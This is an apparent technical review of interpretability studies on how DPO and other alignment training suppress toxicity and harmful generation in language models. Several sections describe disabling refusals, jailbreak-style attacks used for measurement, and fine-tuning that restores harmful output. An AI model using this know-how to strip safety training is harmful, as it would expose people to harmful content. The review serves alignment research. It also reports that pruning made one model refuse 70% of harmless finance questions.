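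The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best, because it brought them down to 12% of stories, the same starting point as the control:

| Further training steps | Pretrained with twists, then fine-tuned to avoid them | Never saw twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The figures in the middle column are for the higher of the two learning rates. The model that had once written twists relearned them faster than the control, which caught up only after many more steps. Nearly all the percentages in the study are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each rests on as few as 16 stories, so any single gap is weak evidence. But all six combinations of fine-tuning method and learning rate were ahead of the control after 30 steps, and the models' loss on stories with twists also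 fell much faster than the control's. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had left part of the ability in place. However, the study tested plot twists and ordinary fine-tuning, and neither team made the same comparison for toxicity after DPO.

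## The case that alignment rebalances the whole network

Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in toxicity mainly to a small set of toxic neurons that fire less after DPO. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the drop those neurons account for in GPT2-medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and got between 2.5% and 24%, depending on the model. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, is also a co-author of the second, the final version of which was presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

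On this account, DPO slightly changes the activation of nearly every MLP neuron. Somewhat more of these changes push the residual stream away from the toxic direction than towards it, which makes the model less toxic.

### Copying activations from one model into the other

The main tool is activation patching, which sets chosen activations in one model to their values in another. Yang and colleagues had the DPO-trained model write 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 challenge prompts and recorded every neuron's average activation. They then held a chosen set of neurons in the original model at those averages while it wrote, and scored the text with Detoxify. If DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, then making the same reduction in the original model should make its text nearly as non-toxic as the trained model's.

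It did not. The team chose the 256 neurons whose value vectors best match the toxicity probe, twice as many as Lee and colleagues had used. In GPT2-medium, patching them lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. Their share of DPO's effect is therefore

$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} \approx 23.9\%$$

The same calculation gives 3.1% for Llama, 2.5% for Gemma and 16.5% for Mistral. An appendix lists a slightly different DPO score for Mistral, which would raise its share to 18.2%. Gemma's score fell by only 0.006, about as much as if seven of the 1,199 continuations had gone from clearly toxic to clearly harmless.

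The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 256 neurons. The original 128 gave similar figures. A stricter selection, which kept only neurons with a toxic word among their top ten tokens, left 59 neurons in GPT2-medium and between 3 and 14 in the other three models. Those 59 still produced 19.7% of DPO's effect, but the share was below 2% in the other models.

Patching in a neuron's average activation is a crude way to copy what DPO did to it. Suppose that after DPO a toxic neuron still has an activation of 1 on one token in 20 and −0.05 on the rest. Its average is 0.0025, so the patch nearly turns the neuron off on the one token where it matters, even though DPO left it active there. For neurons like this, the patch overstates how much DPO reduced their activation, which makes the low percentages more convincing.

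An earlier test on GPT2-medium supports the same conclusion. In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a workshop version of the study, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set toxic neurons' activations to zero and measured the toxicity of the model's text with Perspective. The original model scored 0.453 and the DPO model 0.208. Zeroing the 100 most toxic neurons lowered the score to 0.403, but zeroing 1,000 lowered it only to 0.436, because most of these neurons had slightly negative activations and were already making toxic words less likely. When the team zeroed only neurons with positive average activations, the score never fell below 0.319, even with 2,000 neurons zeroed and perplexity up from 21.7 to 29. DPO reached its much lower score with a perplexity of 23.3.

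The workshop paper also disputes Lee and colleagues' reactivation test, because making seven keys ten times as long drives those neurons far beyond their original activations. It reports a perplexity of 37.3 for the test, which was therefore more harmful than it had seemed.

### How an anti-toxic neuron lowers toxicity

To find out where the rest of the effect comes from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron pushes the residual stream along the probe's vector *W* after DPO:

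$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right) \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

Here *m* is the neuron's average activation and *v* is its value vector, each measured before and after training. A positive Δ means the neuron now contributes less in the toxic direction. Since the value vectors hardly change, Δ is close to the drop in activation multiplied by the value vector's component along *W*.

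The team calls a value vector toxic-aligned if its component along *W* is positive and anti-toxic if it is negative. An anti-toxic vector does not have to promote polite words. Its clearest feature often appears when its sign is reversed. For example, the most anti-toxic vector in GPT2-medium promotes "maniac" and "thug" when reversed. Its neuron therefore makes those words less likely when its activation is positive and more likely when its activation is negative.

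A neuron can therefore lower the toxic projection in four ways, depending on its alignment and on the sign of its activation before DPO. In the invented numbers below, every neuron changes its activation by 0.1 and lowers the projection by 0.04:

| Neuron group | Component of value vector along *W* | Activation before and after | Push along *W* before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 0.4 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
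| Toxic-aligned, negative activation | 0.4 | −0.05 → −0.15 | −0.02 → −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −0.4 | 0.50 → 0.60 | −0.20 → −0.24 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −0.4 | −0.15 → −0.05 | 0.06 → 0.02 |

In the last row, the neuron was adding a little toxicity because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Raising its activation towards zero removes most of that toxicity. Lee and colleagues considered only the group in the first row.

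The sizes of the groups vary by model. In Llama, each group holds about a quarter of the neurons that lower the projection. In GPT2-medium, where most activations are negative, 51% of these neurons are anti-toxic and 39% are toxic-aligned, all with negative activations. Only 7% belong to the group that the original account described, though these neurons make most of the largest individual contributions.

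The formula leaves out attention steps and, like the word lists, a neuron's effect on later layers. It also treats toxicity as a single direction. When the team instead used three directions for different kinds of abusive language, about three-quarters of GPT2-medium's value vectors were toxic-aligned on one and anti-toxic on another, so the four groups were no longer distinct.

### Nearly half the neurons move the other way

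After DPO, between 52% and 58% of MLP neurons, depending on the model, pushed less in the toxic direction, and the rest pushed more. In the workshop version of their paper, Yang and colleagues totalled these changes for GPT2-medium. One group of neurons lowered the projection onto the toxic direction by 48.0, but the rest raised it by 40.8, which cancelled about 85% of the reduction and left a net fall of 7.2.

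The rebalancing looks more like a small bias in a lot of noise than a designed mechanism. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.004 or less, in all four models, between the change in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe. They describe the shifts as "largely random". They also observe that in the four groups activation fell in toxic-aligned neurons and rose in anti-toxic ones, but this follows from how they selected the groups. If its value vector stays the same, a toxic-aligned neuron can lower the projection only if its activation falls.

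*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the shifts are not entirely random. The paper compares DPO with its own method for removing toxicity, and it too finds that DPO makes small changes across many layers and tokens. But the changes are largest in the neurons most aligned with a toxic direction and those most opposed to it, so a plot of each neuron's change against its alignment with that direction is U-shaped.

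The two findings are compatible, because a correlation uses the sign of each change and the plot uses only its size. Gradient descent would also produce something like this. If *d* is again the direction in which the residual stream must move to lower the loss, a training step on a neuron's key changes its activation by an amount proportional to the match between its value vector and *d*:

$$\Delta m_i \propto v_i \cdot d$$

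If *d* points away from toxicity, this lowers the activations of toxic-aligned neurons and raises those of anti-toxic ones, with the largest changes in the most strongly aligned neurons. But a neuron's activation also changes when shifts in earlier layers change its input, and that has little to do with the neuron's own value vector. For most neurons, this second effect is probably much larger and would hide the first in a correlation over the whole network.

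### Patching all four groups

To test whether the small shifts matter for the text, Yang and colleagues patched the four groups into the original model one after another. The toxicity scores were:

| Neurons set to their average after DPO | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
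| Toxic-aligned, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| … and anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| … and toxic-aligned, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO-trained model | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

With all four groups patched, GPT2-medium and Mistral became less toxic than their DPO-trained versions, and Llama and Gemma came close to theirs. The patch can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it copies only the neurons that moved away from toxicity, while DPO also moved some towards it. Patching just the neurons that moved towards toxicity raised the toxicity score in every model, to 0.853 in GPT2-medium and 0.611 in Mistral. It also badly damaged GPT2-medium, raising its log perplexity from 3.08 to 6.05, but perplexity hardly changed in Gemma and Mistral.

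The groups interact, so the steps in the table are not each group's share of the reduction in toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched each group alone in the workshop version, the anti-toxic neurons with positive activations raised GPT2-medium's toxicity score very slightly, from 0.453 to 0.455. When patched after the other three groups, the same neurons lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.114. The percentages for the 256 toxic neurons also measure only what those neurons do alone, and the neurons might matter more in combination with others.

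Patching all four groups also lowered F1 scores on Wikipedia sentences in all four models. GPT2-medium's score fell from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas with DPO it was 0.195. Perplexity barely changed, which is surprising because patching replaces more than half of a model's MLP activations with constants, so F1 is probably the better measure of the damage.

Two further experiments would have made the result stronger. The first would patch every MLP neuron, including those that moved towards toxicity, to show how much of DPO's effect these averages account for. The second would hold the four groups at their own averages from before DPO. Some of the drop in toxicity could come from patched neurons no longer responding to the text, and this control would measure that. The experiment with the opposite neurons shows that the direction of the shift matters, but not how much of the drop the direction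 explains.

### Imitating DPO without training

Yang and colleagues then tried to reproduce DPO's effect without using the trained model. They sorted neurons by alignment and by the sign of their activation, and changed the chosen activations by a small fraction α, always in the direction that lowers the toxic projection. If a neuron's push along *W* is *p*, the edit turns it into

$$p - \alpha\,\lvert p \rvert$$

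This is the same for all four groups. A toxic push shrinks slightly, and an anti-toxic push grows slightly. With α at 1% and 55% of the neurons edited, all four models were at least as mild as after DPO, but their F1 scores were lower:

| | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity, 55% of neurons edited | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
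| Toxicity, 80% of neurons edited | 0.123 | 0.045 | 0.199 | 0.038 |
| F1 after DPO | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| F1, 55% of neurons edited | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| F1, 80% of neurons edited | 0.179 | 0.186 | 0.188 | 0.179 |

The method also works without a probe. The team averaged the embeddings of five obscenities, subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the result in place of *W*. The scores were somewhat worse than with the probe but still far below those of the original models.

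They take this to confirm that DPO works through many tiny shifts along a toxic direction. Some of their results don't fit that explanation. If the edit works by lowering the projection onto that direction, changing activations by 5% should do far more than changing them by 1%. Yet in all four models, editing half of the neurons by 5% reduced toxicity less than editing 55% of them by 1%. In Mistral, the toxicity scores were 0.264 and 0.125, respectively. When they edited the 80% of neurons with the weakest activations in GPT2-medium, where a 1% change is close to nothing, toxicity fell to 0.025.

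The number of edited neurons seems to matter more than the size of the edit, possibly because the edit sets each neuron to 99% or 101% of its *average* activation, which is what the same symbol means elsewhere in the paper. The neuron would then stop responding to the text, a much larger intervention than a 1% change. This would also help explain the loss in F1. Running the edit with α at zero would show whether this explanation is right. Until someone does, the editing results are weak evidence about how DPO works, and the case depends on patching and ablation.

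### Why the workshop paper gave 31.8%

The published figures for the contribution of toxic neurons vary because they measure different quantities. The workshop version reports 31.8% for GPT2-medium, and the final paper reports 23.9%.

The 31.8% is a share of the total downward movement in the probe projection (48.0, before subtracting the upward movement), not a share of the change in toxicity score. It covers every toxic-aligned neuron whose positive activation fell. There are thousands of these, most only weakly aligned with the probe. The same contribution would be more than 200% of the net fall of 7.2, so a percentage of this kind is a poor measure of how toxic the text becomes.

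In the workshop paper, patching this larger group of neurons lowered GPT2-medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.335, which is 48% of DPO's effect. In the final paper, which used a newly trained DPO model and a different scorer, the figure was 41%. For the other models, it was 3% in Llama, 7% in Gemma and 2% in Mistral. Quieting neurons that push towards toxicity therefore explains about half of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium, the model the idea came from, but only if one counts thousands of weakly toxic neurons. It explains very little of the effect in the three newer models.

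*Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a second workshop paper from the same group, reports 4.9%, also measured by projection. It probably defined toxic neurons more narrowly, because it separates out neurons that do not promote toxic words.

### Many neurons, few directions

Other researchers describe the effect of preference training as simple and concentrated, which seems to contradict a picture of tiny shifts everywhere. Raina (2025) and four co-authors argue that DPO acts as "a low rank steering mechanism", moving a model's activations along a small number of directions. Their argument starts from how a transformer picks a word. With *h* as the finished vector and *e* for embeddings, the model's preference for one next token over another is

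$$\log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-) = h \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

The quickest way to increase this preference is to move *h* along the difference between the two embeddings. If the rejected token is usually an obscenity, the differences for many training pairs will share a direction that points away from obscene words. That direction is close to the vector that Yang and colleagues built from ten words.

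Changes in hundreds of thousands of neurons can add up to a shift along a few directions in the residual stream, because the stream sums the neurons' contributions. The individual changes can look random even when their sum points consistently one way. The equation is exact only for a single choice between two tokens, but extending it to the change that training makes inside the network relies on a local approximation (*MetaSteer*, 2026).

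Chaudhury (2025) challenges this view more directly in *Alignment is Localized*, concluding that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers. Chaudhury copied a whole layer's internal state from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version and measured how far the base model's preferences moved towards those of human raters. The effect peaked around layer 8 of 16.

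This is weak evidence against Yang and colleagues, because it comes from 80 pairs of responses about general helpfulness and harmlessness, and from a model whose tuning included more than DPO. A layer's internal state also contains everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream, so a peak at layer 8 doesn't mean that training changed layer 8. The late layers also had oddly little effect, given that copying the last layer's state should transfer nearly all of the tuned model's behaviour.

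For toxicity in particular, the evidence from 2026 favours a distributed account. Besides the measurements by Sepahvand and colleagues, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports poor results on toxicity from a knowledge-erasure method that pushes a model's internal states towards a random vector. The researchers attribute this to toxicity being spread over many layers, and they switched to training several layers at once. But they mention the failure only in passing, and it concerns where toxicity is located, not how DPO suppresses it.

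### What is left of the bypass account

Yang and colleagues reject the claim that DPO works mainly by keeping a few toxic neurons from firing. They do not dispute that the value vectors hardly changed, so the toxic vectors are still there and still promote the same words.

The two accounts also agree that DPO makes many small changes, and both describe a form of bypass. For Lee and colleagues, the changes add up to an offset that matters because it keeps the activations of toxic neurons low. For Yang and colleagues, the changes directly push the residual stream away from the toxic direction, and much of that push would remain even if the toxic neurons fired as before.

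Yang and colleagues also argue that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. The first claim fits their measurements, but the second is a conjecture, and the balance of shifts in GPT2-medium gives some reason to doubt it. Undoing a tenth of all the shifts, in both directions, would reduce the net movement away from toxicity from 7.2 to about 6.5. Cancelling that net movement would require undoing 15% of the shifts away from toxicity and none of the shifts toward it. Random damage is unlikely to be so selective, but further training on toxic text could be, because it pushes neurons throughout the network in the same direction.

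## The case that alignment reorganises harmful generation without erasing it

The studies of toxicity mostly compared weights before and after training or set neurons' activations to chosen values. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead set a tiny fraction of a chat model's weights to zero. This left the model much less able to answer harmful requests but still able to do most other things. The same procedure worked far less well in several base models. They conclude that alignment teaches a model to refuse and also changes which weights harmful answers depend on.

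They measured separability, which is how far one can disable harmful generation in the weights without loss of ordinary ability. A model with high separability still has the weights that let it produce harmful text, and researchers can delete some of them with less damage to its other abilities. The harm tested is also broader than toxicity. Hate speech was one of five test categories, alongside requests for malware and for ways to hurt people.

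### Finding the weights that harmful answers depend on

The team collected harmful requests, together with the answers each model gave once they had disabled its refusals. For every weight *w*, they then calculated a score from the loss on those answers:

$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

The derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in the weight. Multiplying it by the weight gives an estimate of what would happen if the weight were zero:

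$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -I(w)$$

Suppose a weight is 0.02 and the derivative is −0.5. The score is −0.01, so zeroing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer about 1% less likely. If the derivative were +0.5, the score would differ only in sign, but zeroing the weight would make the answer about 1% more likely. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and deleted only weights with negative scores. Deleting weights with positive scores would have been counterproductive. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they zeroed neurons that were already suppressing toxic words.

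The team then scored the weights again on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign of the score, because a weight with a strong influence in either direction could be worth protecting. They deleted the weights that ranked high for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, scattered across MLP and attention layers. Three to seven of the model's MLP neurons contain roughly the same number.

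For Llama-3.1-8B, the team started with the 0.004% of weights that helped harmful answers most, then dropped any that were also in the top 0.07% for ordinary instructions. The final set was no more than about 0.001% of the model, so roughly three-quarters or more of the starting weights must also have mattered for ordinary tasks. If the two rankings were unrelated, fewer than one in a thousand would overlap. Harmful answers therefore rely heavily on general-purpose weights, and the team deleted only the weights left after this filtering.

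Orgad and colleagues claim that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful generation, not that they are sufficient. When they kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed.

### How much harmful generation disappeared

A model that refuses more would seem less harmful, so the team tested the models under attacks that get around refusal. In the hardest test, they also disabled the refusal mechanism. StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier, scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how readily the model complied and how specific its information was.

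In the hardest test, deleting the weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harm score from 0.67 to 0.35 on requests from a dataset that was not used to choose the weights. Qwen2.5-14B ended at 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B at 0.46. On requests like those used to choose the weights, the best settings cut the two Qwen models' scores by more than 90%, from 0.64 and 0.66. The effect is large for such a small deletion, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B kept a good part of their ability to produce harmful output. Under five other kinds of attack, the harm score fell by 32% to more than 99%, depending on the model and the attack.

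The effect also carried over between types of harm. For instance, when the team chose weights using only malware requests, deleting them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The team had removed any request that fit both the category used to choose weights and the one used for testing, so shared examples don't explain the result. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the set for answering trivia questions. The small overlap with trivia is partly due to the method, which removes the weights needed for following ordinary instructions from every set.

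General ability declined slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen2.5-14B. Instruction-following fell the most, largely because the models refused too often. The worst side effect was on harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologised first.

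### Whether any ability would be this easy to cut out

Deleting random weights had almost no effect on harmful or ordinary answers, even when they matched the selected weights in size and in number per weight matrix. Another control spared the selected weights and deleted the next ones in the ranking, which also reduced harmful output, but by less. The ranking therefore picks out the weights that matter most, but there is no sharp boundary between them and the rest.

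To check whether the method would isolate any ability it was applied to, Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual recall, scoring weights by how much they helped the model answer trivia questions. Deleting weights on this basis reduced harmful generation roughly in proportion to factual accuracy, so the method did not isolate factual recall.

The comparison is useful but uneven because it sets a fairly narrow behaviour against a very broad one. Dangerous instructions require facts, so damage to factual recall should also affect them. A narrow, harmless behaviour, such as writing recipes, would be a closer match. If that proved just as separable, the result would be weaker evidence about harm in particular. The researchers acknowledge that other abilities may be separable too.

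### Separability at each stage of training

To compare models, the team varied how many weights they deleted and recorded the largest fall in the harm score for a given loss of trivia accuracy. When they allowed accuracy to fall by at most 0.05, they could cut the harm score by 47.5% in the base Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2% in the aligned version.

The gap almost vanished for Qwen2.5-14B, at 93.5% and 96.3%. The base Qwen model already refused or gave warnings in 48% of its answers, and the team suggests that its pretraining included some alignment data. That can't be the full explanation, because an early version of OLMo-3-7B refused or gave warnings 45% of the time by the same measure, yet was only half as separable.

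OLMo-3-7B offers the most detailed evidence, because researchers can test a saved copy of the model from each stage of its training:

| Latest training stage | Largest fall in harm score under attack | Same, with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
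| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separability came from refusal. Deleting weights made the model refuse more, and much of the benefit disappeared when the team disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onward, the team could impair harmful generation itself. If they allowed trivia accuracy to fall by 0.10, the figures in the last column would be 38.5%, 94.1% and 95.6%, but the DPO model could lose almost a quarter of its 0.44 accuracy.

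This doesn't prove that DPO caused the change, because the DPO model had also had more training than the earlier ones, on different data. The researchers say only a controlled experiment could separate these factors. They have some evidence that learning to follow instructions is not enough to produce the change. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the fall was only 12.2% with refusal disabled.

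Greater separability is compatible with the tiny weight changes that earlier studies found after DPO. A weight's score includes a derivative that depends on all the other weights, so many small changes elsewhere can make harmful answers depend more on a weight that has hardly changed. A useful test would be to delete the same weights from a base model and its aligned version. If harmful generation fell equally in both, alignment would not have reorganised it.

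Leftover refusal could also account for part of the effect. The paper gives four examples of what pruned models (those with the harmful-generation weights deleted) wrote with refusal disabled. Two are a single letter repeated, and the other two read like garbled refusals. Disabling refusal may have left traces of it, which pruning may then have strengthened.

Harmful generation was also easier to separate from ordinary ability in larger models. Orgad and colleagues could not separate the two in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They could in one with 7 billion, but doing so significantly reduced the model's ordinary ability. GPT2-medium, the model behind most of the toxicity findings, is only about a quarter the size of the smaller Qwen model, so their result may not apply to it.

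The weights that matter for harmful generation are few but widely spread. Deleting weights in only five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal. The full effect on harmful generation required deleting weights in half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and no half of the layers in either Qwen model was enough. This fits better with Yang and colleagues' account of changes throughout the network than with a single mechanism in one place.

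### Recognising and explaining harm

Deleting the harmful-generation weights did less damage to a model's understanding of harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores for explaining why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen2.5-14B. Both models still recognised at least 90% of harmful requests, but Llama-3.1-8B also classed 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

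The team had to get past refusals again to measure this, because the pruned models otherwise refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful. Their understanding of harm was largely intact, but an ordinary user would rarely have seen it.

The knowledge needed to give harmful answers also seems to have survived the deletion. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples largely restored harmful generation, although some of the new answers had the form of instructions but no usable content. The deletion therefore did not remove the ability in the strict sense, even though it changed the weights far more abruptly than DPO does.

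The revised paper is more cautious than the April 2026 version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The earlier abstract used the concentration of harmful generation in a few weights to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In the revised version, deleting the harmful-generation weights before such training reduced the wider misbehaviour only occasionally. Deleting a different set of weights, chosen for that purpose, reduced it in every condition. The revised paper treats the two problems as distinct and drops "unified" from its title.

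### An added signal for unsafe requests

An earlier study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), found a more specific change inside the network that helps a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones. (Jain also led the letter-counting experiments.) The study mainly used small transformers and artificial strings. Each string combined a task with material to perform it on, and whether it was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe strings with a special empty token. The team compared three training methods, including DPO, and repeated some measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

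After safety training, the internal states for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. To find out why, the team examined the matrix *W* that contains an MLP layer's key vectors. If training changes it by Δ*W*, then for an input *x* the layer computes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

The second term was close to zero for safe inputs. For unsafe inputs it was larger and pointed mostly in directions that *W* cannot produce from any input. The paper describes this as moving unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights (more exactly, the null space of the transpose of *W*). If the second term lay entirely in those directions, removing them from the output would recover *Wx* exactly. Training would then have left the original computation at that step in place and added a signal that marks the input as unsafe, much like the wrappers in the letter-counting experiments.

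However, there are many directions that *W* cannot produce. GPT2-medium has four times as many neurons per layer as residual stream dimensions, so in a model of that shape the outputs of *W* span at most a quarter of the available dimensions. Even a random vector would have about 87% of its length outside that span. A comparison with ordinary instruction training is more convincing, because that training changed the weights in directions much closer to those that *W* already used.

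Jain and colleagues also tested the mechanism by increasing Δ*W* beyond its trained size. For the weakest of the three training methods, this made the model more resistant to attacks without harming its performance on safe inputs. Attacks that succeeded produced internal states similar to those of safe inputs, so Δ*W* had little effect on them. The mechanism explains how a model identifies requests to refuse, but not why harmful generation becomes easier to disable once the model no longer refuses, a change that Orgad and colleagues found from the DPO stage onward.

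### Separable weights but no safety subspace

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) seems to contradict the claim of separability. The researchers looked for a safety subspace, a set of directions in the weights that affects safe behaviour and little else. If one existed, developers could preserve a model's safety during further training by blocking changes in those directions.

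For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the team subtracted the base model's weights from those of its aligned version. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this difference by how much alignment had changed the weights along them. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along the top-ranked directions.

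The top-ranked directions preserved more of the improvement in maths than random directions did, but also more of the increase in harmfulness. When the team instead trained a model on a mixture of maths and harmful answers and then removed the top-ranked directions, both effects shrank together. They found the same pattern in a small Llama model whose safety training had used only DPO.

In Llama-2-7B, keeping half the directions preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, while keeping random directions preserved 21% to 25%. For maths, the figures were 60% and 50%. The directions that alignment changed most may therefore matter somewhat more for harm than for maths in that model, but the results fall well short of separating the two.

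Both results can hold because Ponkshe and colleagues tested only subspaces built from the main directions of weight changes and of internal activity, which doesn't rule out a small group of individual weights that separates harm from ordinary ability. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by the size of the change, so it could miss such a group. If 0.001% of the weights changed about as much as the average weight, they would contribute about 0.001% of the total squared change, too little to stand out in the ranking. Orgad and colleagues' result would contradict the broader claim that no linear subspace can separate harm from ordinary ability, because changes restricted to a fixed group of weights also form a linear subspace.

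The experiments also measured different things. Orgad and colleagues deleted weights from a finished model to see what its harmful answers depended on at that point, while Ponkshe and colleagues examined which directions later training uses. A model can depend on a few weights at one point and learn to work without them after further training, as the recovery after fine-tuning suggests. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that one can control refusal along particular directions in a fixed model, but they dispute that such directions are specific to safety and stay so as training continues.

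The overlap between harmful and ordinary weights in Llama-3.1-8B also makes the two studies' findings easier to reconcile. Orgad and colleagues found separable weights only after excluding those needed for ordinary tasks, a step that the search for a safety subspace did not include. Model size may also matter, since three of the five models in that search had about 3 billion parameters or fewer.

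### Partisan orientation in Llama-3.1-8B

Alignment also teaches models to avoid taking political sides. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after training with human feedback. The study used a probe that distinguishes tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic members, and measured where each model's internal state fell along the probe's direction for 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be".

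The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the aligned model. The base model's text often took a side, while the aligned model's was balanced throughout. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features related to partisan policy arguments. They were sometimes active in the base model but zero for all 84 prompts in the aligned one.

Some of this difference may come from how Tam made the comparison. Tam fitted the probe only to the aligned model's internal states, and notes that this makes the base model's scores harder to interpret. The paper also doesn't specify which token the internal states came from. Inputs to chat models usually end with the same few formatting tokens. If Tam took the aligned model's states from one of these tokens, the states would look more alike regardless of what the training had done.

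Tam then added individual features to both models' internal states during generation. One feature linked to attacks on President Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the aligned model still gave a neutral description. The partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, so Tam concludes that alignment kept the partisan structure and disconnected it from the output. But the equal movement follows from the arithmetic of adding a feature, which shifts the score by a fixed amount whether or not the model uses that direction. The same applies to the vectors that Lee and colleagues subtracted from the residual stream.

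On its own, the failure to restore partisan text fits removal better than bypass. Tam's earlier work on the aligned model is better evidence of bypass, because pushing the model's internal state along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance in some answers. In the new experiment, the Biden feature moved the score only about an eighth as far as the whole direction did at the same setting. Alignment may therefore have weakened the link between partisan structure and output without cutting it, so that the aligned model needs a stronger push than the base model.

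## The case that toxicity can be removed

DPO's loss rewards a model for making toxic text less likely but doesn't specify how. If this training leaves toxic weights in place, researchers can change those weights directly or train on a loss that penalises the toxic information inside the model. They have tried both since 2024. Their methods make harmful output rarer, but it is much less certain that they remove the ability to produce it. In GPT2-medium, an intervention that involved no further training reversed about a third of the effect of one of the strongest methods so far.

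### Editing one layer with a single example

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from the bypass finding and asked whether they could alter the toxic weights themselves. Their method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), comes from knowledge editing, a set of techniques for changing particular facts in a model without retraining it. DINM uses a single example made up of a harmful request, an unsafe answer and a safe answer.

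The first step is to choose a layer. The team runs the model on both answers, records the residual stream *h* after every layer, and picks the layer where the two are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

They call the matrix of value vectors in that layer's MLP the toxic region. (For Lee and colleagues, the term meant a part of the residual-stream space, so the two papers use it for different things.) They then freeze every other weight and train this one matrix for a few steps on

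$$\mathcal{L} = -c\,\log p(\text{safe answer} \mid \text{harmful request}) + \text{KL on an ordinary request}$$

The first term makes the safe answer more likely, and the second keeps the model's response to an ordinary request close to what it was. They also end every request with a sentence instructing the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

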